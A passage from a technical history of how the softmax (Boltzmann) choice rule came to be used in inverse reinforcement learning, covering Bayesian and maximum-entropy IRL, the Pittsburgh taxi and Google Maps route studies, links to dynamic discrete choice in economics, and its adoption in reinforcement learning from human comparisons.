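Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated expert. One learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm, and they stopped it just short of the optimal policy. The other maximized its expected reward over slightly fewer future steps than the problem called for. Their method was substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm at recovering the rewards and good policies. In a 16-state problem, samples from the computed posterior also looked close to the true distribution of rewards that would have produced the same behaviour.

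Neither expert chose by the softmax rule, so the results suggest that the likelihood can work even when errors arise in other ways. The short-sighted expert, for example, makes the same mistake whenever it returns to the same state, while the likelihood treats repeated mistakes as independent. But the experts were close to optimal, and the method was compared only with an algorithm that assumes perfect choice. A likelihood with a lapse rate might have done equally well. The paper gives no value for α in these experiments and contains no human data.

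### Smoothing a jump

Neu and Szepesvári instead wanted to find a reward whose optimal policy matches the expert's. They measured the mismatch by the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities, giving more weight to states the expert visits often. They planned to reduce this mismatch by gradient descent.

The optimal policy is a problem for this plan because it provides no gradient to follow. If the left road is worth θ and the right road is worth 0, the optimal choice jumps from right to left as θ rises past 0 and stays the same everywhere else.

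Neu and Szepesvári therefore pass the Q-values through what they call "a suitable smooth mapping", which turns them into a policy that is close to optimal. They introduce the softmax with the words "One possibility, utilized in our experiments". If π(a|x) is the probability of action a in state x, its derivative with respect to a reward parameter θ is

∂π(a|x)/∂θ = β × π(a|x) × [∂Q*(x, a)/∂θ − sum over all actions b of π(b|x) × ∂Q*(x, b)/∂θ]

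The term in brackets compares how much a change in θ raises the value of this action with how much it raises the value of the average action. In the example with two roads, the slope for going left is β × π × (1 − π). At β = 2, this is 0.5 when θ = 0 and 0.21 when θ = 1. At β = 20 and θ = 1, it is about 0.00000004. A large β closely approximates perfect choice but brings back the flat regions that the softmax was meant to remove, so the best β for the search need not reflect how often people make mistakes.

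Softmax makes the policy a smooth function of Q*, but Q* itself has kinks as a function of the reward. This is because Q* is computed by taking the best action at every later step, and which action is best changes with the reward. Neu and Szepesvári prove that Q* still has a derivative for almost all parameter values, and that a learner can compute it by evaluating the current optimal policy with the reward replaced by its derivative. Their proof does not depend on the exponential in softmax, so another smooth mapping from Q* to a policy would also have worked.

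According to a footnote, strictly random policies have a second benefit, which is that they "force the uniqueness of the solution" when the expert's policy is deterministic. This is partly right, because doubling all the rewards leaves an optimal policy unchanged but makes a softmax policy less random. But if the expert never errs, no finite rewards fit best unless something limits their size, as with someone who always picks tea. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the softmax policy unchanged.

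Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) later worked out the exact extent of this ambiguity in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, which leads them to choose by a softmax, they described all the rewards that produce a given policy. They showed that choices made in a single environment with a single discount factor are not enough to identify the reward, but that a learner can narrow down the possibilities by watching the agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

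### What the gradient experiments measured

Neu and Szepesvári tested their method on 10-by-10 grids where each move succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a weighted sum of five features of each square, and the data were ten runs of 100 steps each. They compared three versions of their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's earlier max margin method. One version used plain gradients, one adapted its step sizes with RPROP, and one used natural gradients, which correct for how the reward is parameterized. In some tests they also mixed the features together or added noise to them.

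| Features given to the learner | Natural gradients | RPROP | Plain gradients | Max margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Linearly transformed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| With added noise | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The numbers are average mismatches with the expert's policy, so lower is better. Natural gradients also beat max margin in a second task, steering a boat across a small lake while the wind changed.

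The expert in the grids followed the optimal policy, so there were no errors for the softmax to explain. Once the algorithm had found a reward, Neu and Szepesvári computed and scored the optimal policy for it, not the softmax policy. They used the softmax to search for the reward and never proposed it as a theory of how experts choose.

### Later Bayesian methods

Bayesian researchers mostly kept Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood but disagreed about how to use it. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) adopts their formulation for a learner that chooses which states to ask an expert about. Choi and Kim objected to averaging over the posterior because the softmax likelihood is never zero, so the average includes rewards under which the expert was making mistakes.

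They gave an example with five states in a row, a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. The learner sees the correct action in every state and has to infer the two end rewards. Even with a prior centred on the true values, the average reward under the posterior makes the wrong action optimal in the leftmost state. The most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, gives the right policy. Ramachandran and Amir had preferred the average because the posterior often has several peaks, and a single peak may not represent it well. The example shows that tolerance of errors can lead to the wrong policy when there are few observations, but it does not refute their argument.

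Choi and Kim use gradients to search for the MAP estimate, and they accept that the search may end at a local optimum. McFadden had guaranteed that the logit model's log-likelihood has no false optima, but only when values are linear in the unknown parameters. Choi and Kim prove that Q* is a convex function of the reward. This makes the log-likelihood a difference of two convex functions, one from the numerator of the softmax and one from the denominator, and such a difference can have local maxima that are not global.

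They also show that five earlier algorithms are equivalent to MAP estimation if the likelihood is the exponential of β times the algorithm's own score for how well a reward fits the data. Neu and Szepesvári's squared mismatch is one such score. Exponentiation can turn almost any score into a likelihood, whether or not the score describes how anyone makes errors.

In grid experiments with simulated optimal experts, Choi and Kim compared Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood with one based on squared mismatch and one based on maximum entropy, using the same prior for all three. On the smaller grids, the value lost by following the learned reward was almost the same for each likelihood, for example 0.16, 0.17 and 0.19 in the simplest problem. In the hardest problem, the losses were 0.87, 1.21 and 1.88. This is some evidence that the per-action softmax works well for learning from optimal experts.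 The comparison does not test the exponential, because all three likelihoods use one, and it provides no evidence about human error.

Planning still took most of the computation. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note that the basic Bayesian method has to compute Q-values from rewards at every iteration, perhaps thousands of times. They instead sample mainly in the space of Q-values and compute rewards from those. The softmax likelihood depends only on Q-values, and calculating the reward from them takes far less computation than planning, because it only requires subtracting the value expected from the next time step onwards.

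The denominator becomes a problem again when there are too many possible actions to list. A person guiding a robot arm can move it along infinitely many paths, so the denominator is an integral over all of them, and the rule that Ramachandran and Amir found easy to reason with becomes hard to compute. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) sorts earlier responses into three kinds: ignoring the integral, estimating it from samples, and replacing it with the reward of the best path. The paper instead uses a sampling method from statistics.

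### Maximum likelihood

A simpler approach is to drop the prior and find the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combines the two uses of the softmax from 2007, as a likelihood and as a source of gradients. Vroman also uses the softmax inside the planner, which averages the Q-values at each later step using the softmax probabilities instead of assuming the best action. The agent therefore expects to keep making errors, as in the 2005 maze model.

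Vroman's main reason for using the Boltzmann rule is that it makes the likelihood infinitely differentiable, "although, in practice, other mappings could be used". The thesis adds that the rule is a model of human decision making, and cites Luce. By then, engineers were citing the psychology, but as a supporting reason. Vroman sets β to 0.75 without fitting it to anyone's behaviour.

The change removes the kinks in Q*, but convergence is no longer guaranteed. Ordinary value iteration always converges when the agent discounts future rewards. Vroman left open whether the softmax version does so over an unlimited horizon, and ran it for a limited number of steps. In a demonstration on a 5-by-5 grid, the algorithm was given one path that reached a goal while avoiding puddles. It inferred a high reward for the goal and a lower reward for puddles than for dry ground. The path was one of many equally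 short routes, and it was most probable if the expert had avoided the puddles on purpose.

More recent work makes further use of the rule's algebra. As in the tea and coffee example, a learner that knows how often an agent takes each action can calculate the differences in value directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces maximum-likelihood estimation to two standard tasks. A classifier first estimates the probability of each action, and a series of regressions then solves a linear equation for the reward. In the paper's experiments, this method performs as well as or better than maximum-entropy methods, without their more specialized algorithms.

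### Experts who are still learning

All these methods keep Ramachandran and Amir's assumption that the expert's policy stays the same. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In one of their examples, the user of a film recommender is still finding out which genres he likes, so his early choices are weaker evidence of his tastes than his later ones. They ask what an observer can infer from the choices alone, under two models of such a learner.

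In the first model, the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero as the number of choices grows. An observer can predict the best action well by naming whatever the learner did last, but cannot recover the rest of the reward function. A user who watches only thrillers from the start may love thrillers and hate everything else, or may like all genres equally. The user has no regret and behaves identically in either case.

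In the second model, the learner chooses by a softmax over its current reward estimates, which approach the true rewards. The observer can now count how often the learner takes each action and take logarithms of the frequencies to estimate the values. Suppose the user picks thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%. With β = 1, a thriller is worth 1.25 more to him than a comedy, and a comedy 0.69 more than a western. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the total error of this method. If the learner's errors shrink fast enough and no action becomes too rare, the observer's average error per step falls towards zero.

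An observer can learn how much someone values their less-preferred options only if the person sometimes chooses them, at rates that depend on their value. The softmax rule assumes that people choose this way. If the user instead watches two comedies and one western out of curiosity and never returns to either genre, the same calculation still assigns comedies a higher value than westerns, but the difference reflects only how many of each he happened to try.

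Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality does not model learning or exploration. They add that it does not capture humans' bounded rationality either, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action. They proved theorems and did not test either model on people.

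## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from taxi routes to neural networks

The two 2007 papers applied the softmax to single actions and gave little reason for choosing the exponential. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) at Carnegie Mellon University derived the exponential from a general principle of statistics, applied it to whole routes and tested it on real people's driving. They wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about, so that a navigation system could predict their routes and recommend similar ones.

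### Matching a driver's habits

Ziebart and colleagues describe each route by its feature counts, such as its miles of interstate and its number of left turns. A route's reward is a weighted sum of these counts, and the learner has to find the weights. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that a learner can do as well as the expert without finding the right weights. If the learner's routes have the same average feature counts as the expert's, they earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

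Many ways of driving have the same averages. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper, gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and driving in circles on that one.

To pick a single distribution over routes, the group used the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes had proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Among all the distributions that match the observed averages, the principle selects the most even one, because any other would imply preferences that the averages do not support. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey had already made this argument in a 2007 extended abstract, for the case where the modeller has no additional knowledge. The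 argument concerns how little a modeller should assume, and does not show that drivers spread their choices this evenly.

The selected distribution is

P(route) = exp(w · f(route)) / Z

where f(route) is the list of feature counts, w is the list of weights, and Z is the partition function, summed over all possible routes. This is the softmax rule with whole routes as the options and β absorbed into the weights. The exponent is linear in the feature counts because the modeller chose to match their averages. A modeller who also matched the averages of their squares would get squared terms in the exponent.

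Suppose two routes lead to the airport, one with one bridge and the other with two, and a driver's trips average 1.25 bridges. The driver must take the first route 75% of the time and the second 25%. The second route is a third as likely as the first, so the weight on bridges, w, satisfies exp(w) = 1/3, which gives w = −ln 3, or about −1.10.

With only two routes, the average number of bridges determines the probabilities, so there is no need to maximize entropy. If we add a third route with three bridges, which the driver never takes, probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0% still match the average, but so do 87.5%, 0% and 12.5%. Maximizing entropy gives about 79%, 17% and 4%, with a weight of −1.51. The driver's behaviour hasn't changed, yet the estimated dislike of bridges has grown by more than a third because it must now also account for the driver avoiding the third route. The estimate therefore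 depends on which routes the analyst includes.

### A likelihood without false minima

Maximizing entropy in this way gives the same weights as maximizing the likelihood of the observed routes. The average log-likelihood of a route is w · f̃ − ln Z(w), where f̃ is the average of the observed feature counts. The first term is linear in the weights and ln Z is convex, so the log-likelihood is concave. This is McFadden's result for the logit model, with routes as the options and feature counts as their attributes.

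The 2007 models lack this guarantee because Q* contains maxima, unlike the reward of a whole route. The guarantee requires rewards that are linear in the weights and, in the 2008 version, actions with deterministic outcomes.

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed average feature counts minus the expected counts under the model. In the example with two airport routes, the learner starts with a weight of 0, which gives an expected count of 1.5 bridges per trip. The observed average is 1.25, so the gradient is −0.25 and the learner lowers the weight until the two counts agree, at −1.10.

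Computing the expected counts seems to require a sum over every route, but a backward pass and a forward pass through the road network are enough:

1. Give the destination a score of 1 and every other junction a score of 0.
2. Work backward. Give each road the exponential of its reward times the score of the junction it leads to, and give each junction the sum of the scores of the roads leaving it. Repeat this for as many rounds as the longest route allowed. The score at the origin is then Z.
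3. At each junction, divide each road's score by the junction's score to get the probability of taking that road.
4. Work forward from the origin, using these probabilities to find how often the model expects a driver to use each road.
5. Multiply these frequencies by the features of the roads, compare the totals with the observed counts, adjust the weights and start again.

The method works because the exponential of a sum is a product, so routes with the same ending can share most of the calculation. The 1.1 trillion twenty-step routes in the earlier example visit, between them, at most 841 squares on an open grid. Twenty rounds of calculation over those squares take about 67,000 multiplications.

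### Label bias

Ziebart and colleagues objected that applying the softmax at each action can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose a driver can travel from A to B by a direct road or by a road that soon forks into two, and all three routes are equally good. Under the per-action rule of 2007, the driver takes each road out of A half the time, so the direct route gets 50% of the trips and the two routes through the fork get 25% each. Under the maximum-entropy model, each route gets one third.

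Researchers in natural language processing had already seen the same effect in models of word sequences and called it label bias. The effect can make the best route less probable than a worse one. If one of the routes through the fork is better than the other two routes by 0.1, the per-action rule gives it about 28% of the trips and the direct route 48%. The maximum-entropy model gives the better route 36% and the direct route 32%.

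The objection assumes that drivers choose among whole routes, each a separate option. But if the two routes through the fork differ only in which side of a small park they pass, they are like the red bus and the blue bus, and a sensible forecast would leave the direct route with half the trips, as the per-action rule does. Maximum entropy removes label bias by applying the independence of irrelevant alternatives to whole routes, where near-duplicates are most common. Deciding which error is worse requires data on real drivers.

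### Twenty-five taxi drivers

The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The researchers divided the GPS records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns.

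The main competitor was max-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich had introduced in 2006. It searches for weights under which the driver's route beats every alternative by a margin, requiring a larger margin over routes that differ more from the driver's. Its hinge loss is also convex, and it needs only an ordinary route planner, but it assigns no probabilities to choices. It works poorly when no weights make the observed routes both optimal and clearly better than the rest. If a driver takes the tunnel on Monday and the bridge on Tuesday for the same trip, no weights can make each day's route beat the other by a margin.

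Each model received the start and end of a trip and predicted the route between them.

| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | None |
| Max-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | None |
| Per-action softmax, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Per-action softmax, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | None |
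| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, with differences statistically significant at the 1% level. Its routes matched 3.5 percentage points more of the drivers' distance than max-margin planning's did, but only 1.1 to 1.5 points more than the per-action softmax's. The methods of 2007 could therefore already provide most of its 6.4-point advantage over the fastest route.

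Unlike the experiments with simulated experts, this one tested the softmax rule on choices people made while working. But the first two measures test the rule less directly than they appear to. The most likely route under the maximum-entropy model is the one with the highest reward, so these measures evaluate the learned weights and do not depend on how the model spreads probability over the other routes.

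Log-probability does depend on that spread, and by this measure the drivers' routes were typically about 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy as under the per-action rule. But the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the per-action rule. To save time, the researchers trained the maximum-entropy model on a limited class of reasonably good routes. If they also computed its log-probabilities within that class, the model had fewer routes to divide its probability among.

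The study gives log-probabilities for only two models, and both use an exponential. It included no lapse rate, no probit model (which replaces the logistic curve with the normal one), and no correction for overlapping routes. The results support modelling noise over assuming drivers are optimal, and give some support to applying the softmax to routes instead of actions. They do not show that the exponential describes drivers better than another noise rule would.

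The researchers also fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so the model's randomness includes disagreements between them. To see how much people disagree about routes, they surveyed 21 students about familiar trips for the companion paper. One trip had seven possible routes, and no more than eight students favoured the same one under any of six conditions, such as rush hour or after snow. Only six students kept the same favourite under all six conditions. The companion paper attributes the remaining randomness in its model to unobserved influences.

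The model improved when its features covered more of those influences. With features for traffic reports, time of day and individual roads, and with 80% of the trips used for training, its routes overlapped with the drivers' for 82.6% of the distance, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route. The richer features and extra data together improved the match more than switching from modeling actions to modeling routes had.

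The same model correctly predicted 93.2% of turns at intersections, compared with 86.2% for the best model based on how often drivers had made each turn before. Combined with Bayes' rule, it could also infer a driver's destination, as Baker and colleagues' observers inferred the goals of aliens in a maze. After the first tenth of a trip, its predictions were on average 6.7 kilometres from the true destination, a kilometre closer than those of the best version of an earlier system.

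### Chance outcomes

The 2008 formula is exact only when the outcome of every action is certain. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies the weight of each path by the probability of the chance events on it. This makes the modelled person too willing to take risks. Suppose a safe option is worth 0 and a gamble is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2. The gamble's weight is half of exp(2) plus half of exp(−2), or 3.76, while the safe option's weight is 1. The person therefore gambles 79% of the time, although both options are worth the same on average.

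Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by maximizing causal entropy, which is the uncertainty in each action given only what the person has seen so far. The solution is a recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the expected value of V in the next state

V(s) = ln [sum over all actions a of exp(Q(s, a))]

P(action a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

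The gamble is now worth 0, like the safe option, so the person takes it half the time. The problem remains convex for linear rewards, even with random outcomes. Replacing the log of the sum in the second line with a maximum turns the recursion into ordinary value iteration.

These equations apply a softmax at each action, as in 2007, but the "soft" Q-values remove label bias. In the example with three equal routes, the fork has a value of ln 2, or about 0.69, because two routes continue from it. The driver heads for the fork two thirds of the time and then takes each branch half the time, so each route has a probability of one third.

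Whether a fork should get this bonus depends on where the randomness comes from. If the driver will have some passing reason to prefer one branch when she gets there, having two branches is an advantage. If the randomness comes from mistakes, two equally good branches are worth no more to her than one.

Ziebart and colleagues also argued that their distribution gives the smallest worst-case error, measured by log-probability, when a forecaster knows only the average feature counts and how the world responds to actions. This gives a cautious forecaster a reason to use the distribution, but it still does not imply that people's choices follow it.

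The 2010 experiments used simulated agents. In one, the learner saw five noisy attempts to hover a helicopter. No cost function made these attempts optimal, so max-margin planning produced a poor controller. The causal-entropy method learned a cost function whose optimal controller did at least as well as the attempts it learned from.

In another experiment, a simulated mechanic tested and repaired cars. The researchers added normally distributed noise to the value of each action and had the mechanic take the action with the highest total, which is Thurstone's rule extended to many options. The causal-entropy model's error rate quickly approached the lowest that the noise allowed. A softmax model can therefore predict a chooser who does not follow the softmax rule, at least when the task is to name the most likely action. The causal-entropy model also beat a model that only counted past actions,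 but the researchers did not compare it with one that assumed normal noise.

### The same equations in economics

The economist John Rust had published this recursion in 1987. His field, dynamic discrete choice, extends McFadden's logit model from single choices to sequences. McFadden's random term becomes a bonus on each action, which the person can see and the analyst cannot. If the bonuses are Gumbel-distributed and independent across actions and over time, the choices the analyst observes follow a softmax over soft Q-values. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call causal-entropy IRL "nearly isomorphic" to these models. A theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, with matching scales, the two give every sequence of states and actions the same probability, so no amount of such data can distinguish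 them.

The models still differ in how they explain behaviour. Suppose a driver leaves her usual route one morning. In Rust's model, she has a good reason that the analyst cannot see, such as a parcel to drop off. In the per-action model of 2007, she has made a mistake, which a helpful navigation system might try to prevent. Under a literal reading of the entropy model, she likes to vary her behaviour. Rawat and Rust do not see why people would care about randomness for its own sake.

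They say the Gumbel assumption, "while restrictive, dramatically reduces computational burden". It gives exact formulas for the choice probabilities and for the expected value of a future choice. Normally distributed bonuses give neither, so the analyst has to approximate both. They say computational considerations also drove the assumption that bonuses are independent over time. That assumption rules out a driver who avoids one street all week because of roadworks missing from the analyst's data.

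Rawat and Rust also show why a good fit may be weak evidence for the softmax rule. An analyst who can assign any reward to each action can set the reward to the logarithm of how often people take that action. The model then fits any behavior perfectly, as long as people sometimes take each action. Data can count against the rule only if something limits the possible rewards, as the 22 features did in the taxi study.

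### Neural rewards

A weighted sum of features cannot represent every preference. For example, a driver might like fast roads in daylight but avoid them at night, and a linear model cannot represent this unless someone adds a feature that combines road speed with time of day.

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun kept the maximum-entropy model of behaviour but replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown function. They called the behaviour model "convenient for IRL, because its likelihood is differentiable". They noted that it had been used extensively on human demonstrations and that, under the model, people are more consistent when the stakes are high, but they did not compare it with other noise rules.

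On simulated grids with a nonlinear reward, their method matched the performance of the true reward after 16 or more examples, while linear maximum entropy did worse. The maximum-entropy model generated the examples for these tests, so its assumption about noise was guaranteed to hold. When the method also learned how much each feature mattered, the likelihood was generally no longer convex, so the researchers restarted the search from several random points to avoid poor local optima.

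In 2015, Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner represented the reward with a neural network. Their method, deep MaxEnt, keeps MaxEnt's backward and forward passes. For each road, the learner subtracts the expected number of visits from the observed number, then uses the chain rule to compute how each weight should change.

The loss is still convex in the rewards, but the rewards are no longer linear in the network's weights, so the loss is not convex in those weights. Suppose a network with two weights, u and v, computes the weight on bridges in the two-route airport example as u × v. The best value is −1.10, which the learner can reach with u = 1 and v = −1.10 or with u = −1 and v = 1.10. The loss is 0.56 at both points but 0.69 halfway between them, where both weights are 0. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Local minima are therefore possible in larger networks,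 and McFadden's guarantee no longer applies.

Exact computation also stops being tractable for a robot arm, which moves continuously, because no backward pass can visit all its states. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, instead estimates Z from a sample of paths. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the method trains a policy to generate the samples, corrects for the policy producing some paths more often than others, and updates the policy only a little between changes to the reward.

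In the airport example, a weight of −ln 3 gives the two routes exponentiated rewards of 1/3 and 1/9, which sum to a Z of 0.44. Suppose the sampler picks the first route 90% of the time. The correction divides each exponentiated reward by the probability of drawing that route, so a draw of the first route gives an estimate of 0.37 for Z and a draw of the second gives 1.11. These estimates average to 0.44 over many draws, but a learner with only a few samples will usually underestimate Z.

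Researchers had given up convexity to allow flexible rewards, and exact computation of Z to handle continuous movement. They kept differentiability, which Levine and colleagues had called convenient. Later methods avoid computing Z by training a second network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018), that network still compares the exponential of a learned score with the probability of the learner's action.

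### Routes at the scale of Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published application, in which Google researchers repeated the taxi experiment with a model of 360 million parameters trained on 110 million trips. Compared with a baseline that used hand-tuned penalties, the model suggested the traveller's exact route 15.9% more often for cars and 24.1% more often for two-wheelers.

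To compare methods, the researchers also trained smaller models in nine metropolitan areas. The table shows the percentage of routes each method predicted exactly, first with a linear reward and then with a neural network plus a separate adjustment for every road segment.

| Method | Cars, linear | Cars, neural | Two-wheelers, linear | Two-wheelers, neural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-margin planning | 42.4 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 52.2 |
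| Per-action softmax | 45.2 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 55.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 54.9 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 55.6 |

Both softmax methods again beat max-margin planning by about three points, but maximum entropy lost its advantage over the per-action rule. The per-action rule also assigned higher probabilities to the observed routes in three of the four comparisons, the reverse of the result in Pittsburgh. Label bias seems to matter little for predicting routes on real roads. A more flexible reward added about five points, far more than the choice between the two softmax models did.

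The receding-horizon method applies the softmax to a limited number of steps and assumes the traveller takes the best route afterwards. A horizon of one step gives the per-action rule, and an infinite horizon gives maximum entropy. A ten-step horizon gave the best results, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that travellers may weigh all the options nearby and only approximate the rest of the trip. The evidence for this plausible theory of human planning is thin, because the new method beat the next-best one by only about 0.2 percentage points for both cars (p = 0.051) and two-wheelers (p = 0.122).

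In practice, maximum entropy's loss also sometimes shot up when road costs were close to zero. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks before moving on, and each circuit costs 0.5. There are 2^k ways to make k circuits, each with a weight of exp(−0.5k), so their total weight is about 1.21^k. This grows without limit as k increases, so Z is infinite. The model is defined only if each circuit costs more than ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers proved a general version of this condition and showed that the per-action rule and max-margin planning do not have the problem.

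The data have a weakness as evidence about human choice that more trips cannot fix. They came from people using the app's active navigation mode, many of whom were probably following routes that Google had suggested. The learned rewards also absorbed errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large reward for driving through it. This reward is useful for navigation because it offsets the map's error, but it does not measure drivers' preferences.

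As in Neu and Szepesvári's method, the softmax is used only to learn the rewards. The finished system stores those rewards and returns the route with the highest total.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Statisticians and economists now treat maximum-entropy IRL and dynamic discrete choice as versions of one problem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the same softmax for both. It fixes β at 1, as is standard, because choices determine only the product of β and the reward scale. Other recent methods do not require a model of how the world responds to actions. Rawat and Rust describe one from 2025 that trains two neural networks, one for the Q-values and one for the expected value of the next state, and computes the reward from the difference.

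They also describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, who applied adversarial IRL to readers of serial fiction. After each episode, a reader decides whether to continue, and the model's state includes the text of the episodes. Lee and colleagues used the learned rewards to predict how readers would respond to different paywalls, and concluded that publishers could earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free.

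Lee and colleagues set the value of quitting to zero to separate a reader's enjoyment of the current episode from the expectation of better ones. Economists have long used this kind of assumption, but Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous". If the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed choices perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when prices change.

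## Deep reinforcement learning from human comparisons, 2017

Ziebart and colleagues could learn from how taxi drivers drove, but few people could demonstrate a backflip by controlling the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. Most people would recognize a good backflip when they saw one, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built on that ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They then fitted a neural network to the answers and trained the agent to score well on it. They interpreted the answers using the softmax rule, which they adjusted because people sometimes give the wrong answer even when the right one is obvious.

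### A menu of two

The partition function could have over a trillion terms for demonstrated routes, but it has only two when someone compares two clips, one for each. The researchers also know exactly which options the person had, so their estimates don't depend on an analyst's list of alternatives, as the estimated dislike of bridges did in the airport example.

The learner doesn't need Q-values either. It scores a clip by adding up the predicted rewards for the steps shown, so it can process a comparison without planning. The agent still has to learn how to earn those rewards, but that learning isn't part of the likelihood calculation.

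If R1 and R2 are the summed predicted rewards of the two clips, the rule is

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(R1) / [exp(R1) + exp(R2)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model with β set to 1. Suppose the network predicts an average reward of 0.10 per step in one 25-step clip and 0.06 in another. The sums are 2.5 and 1.5, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 0.73. The network learns by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. A person can also declare a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip. If they say they can't compare the clips, the researchers discard the pair.

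The sum gives every step equal weight, as if people didn't care when things happen within a clip. It also assumes that people judge clips by reward rather than regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Because the two clips generally start in different situations, one may look better only because the agent began it in a better position. Contractors were told to ignore how the agent had reached that position and judge only what they saw happen.

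Training consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward network to the comparisons collected so far.

The system rescales the predicted rewards to a fixed standard deviation before the agent uses them. This discards the product of β and the reward scale, so the method never estimates how noisy people are.

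### Taken from statistics and psychology

Christiano and colleagues say their formula follows the Bradley–Terry model and is a special case of the "Luce-Shephard choice rule", the softmax rule for choosing among two or more options. They cite Bradley and Terry, Shepard, and Luce. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Ramachandran and Amir had cited any of them.

The 2017 paper credits no IRL paper for its choice formula. It cites Ng and Russell when it explains that IRL needs demonstrations, and guided cost learning as an example of scaling up reward learning. It doesn't cite Ziebart and colleagues. RLHF seems to have taken the formula from statistics and psychology, independently of IRL, but missing citations can't rule out an influence, and guided cost learning uses the same exponential.

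*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* also compares rewards to Elo ratings in chess. The difference in summed reward between two clips predicts how likely a person is to prefer one of them, just as the difference in rating between two players predicts how likely one is to beat the other. In the common logistic version of Elo, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 points. But a chess player keeps the same rating over many games, while the agent keeps producing new clips, so the network has to compute a clip's rating from its contents, even if nobody has judged it.

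The paper assumes the exponential and does not argue for it over other curves. The citations and the analogy are not evidence that people compare clips this way.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Researchers in that field had tried several choice models, including alternatives to Boltzmann rationality.

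Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, because an expert can neither write down a reward for a swarm nor demonstrate the right behaviour. Instead, the expert watches a whole run and says whether it beats the best one so far. The learner scores each run by a weighted sum of features, such as the share of time the robot spends in each kind of situation. It tries to make the preferred run score at least one point higher than the other, with a penalty for any shortfall. The penalty is a convex hinge loss, as in max-margin planning, and again involves no probabilities. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn competent behaviour in two simulated problems, one of them a model of cancer treatment.

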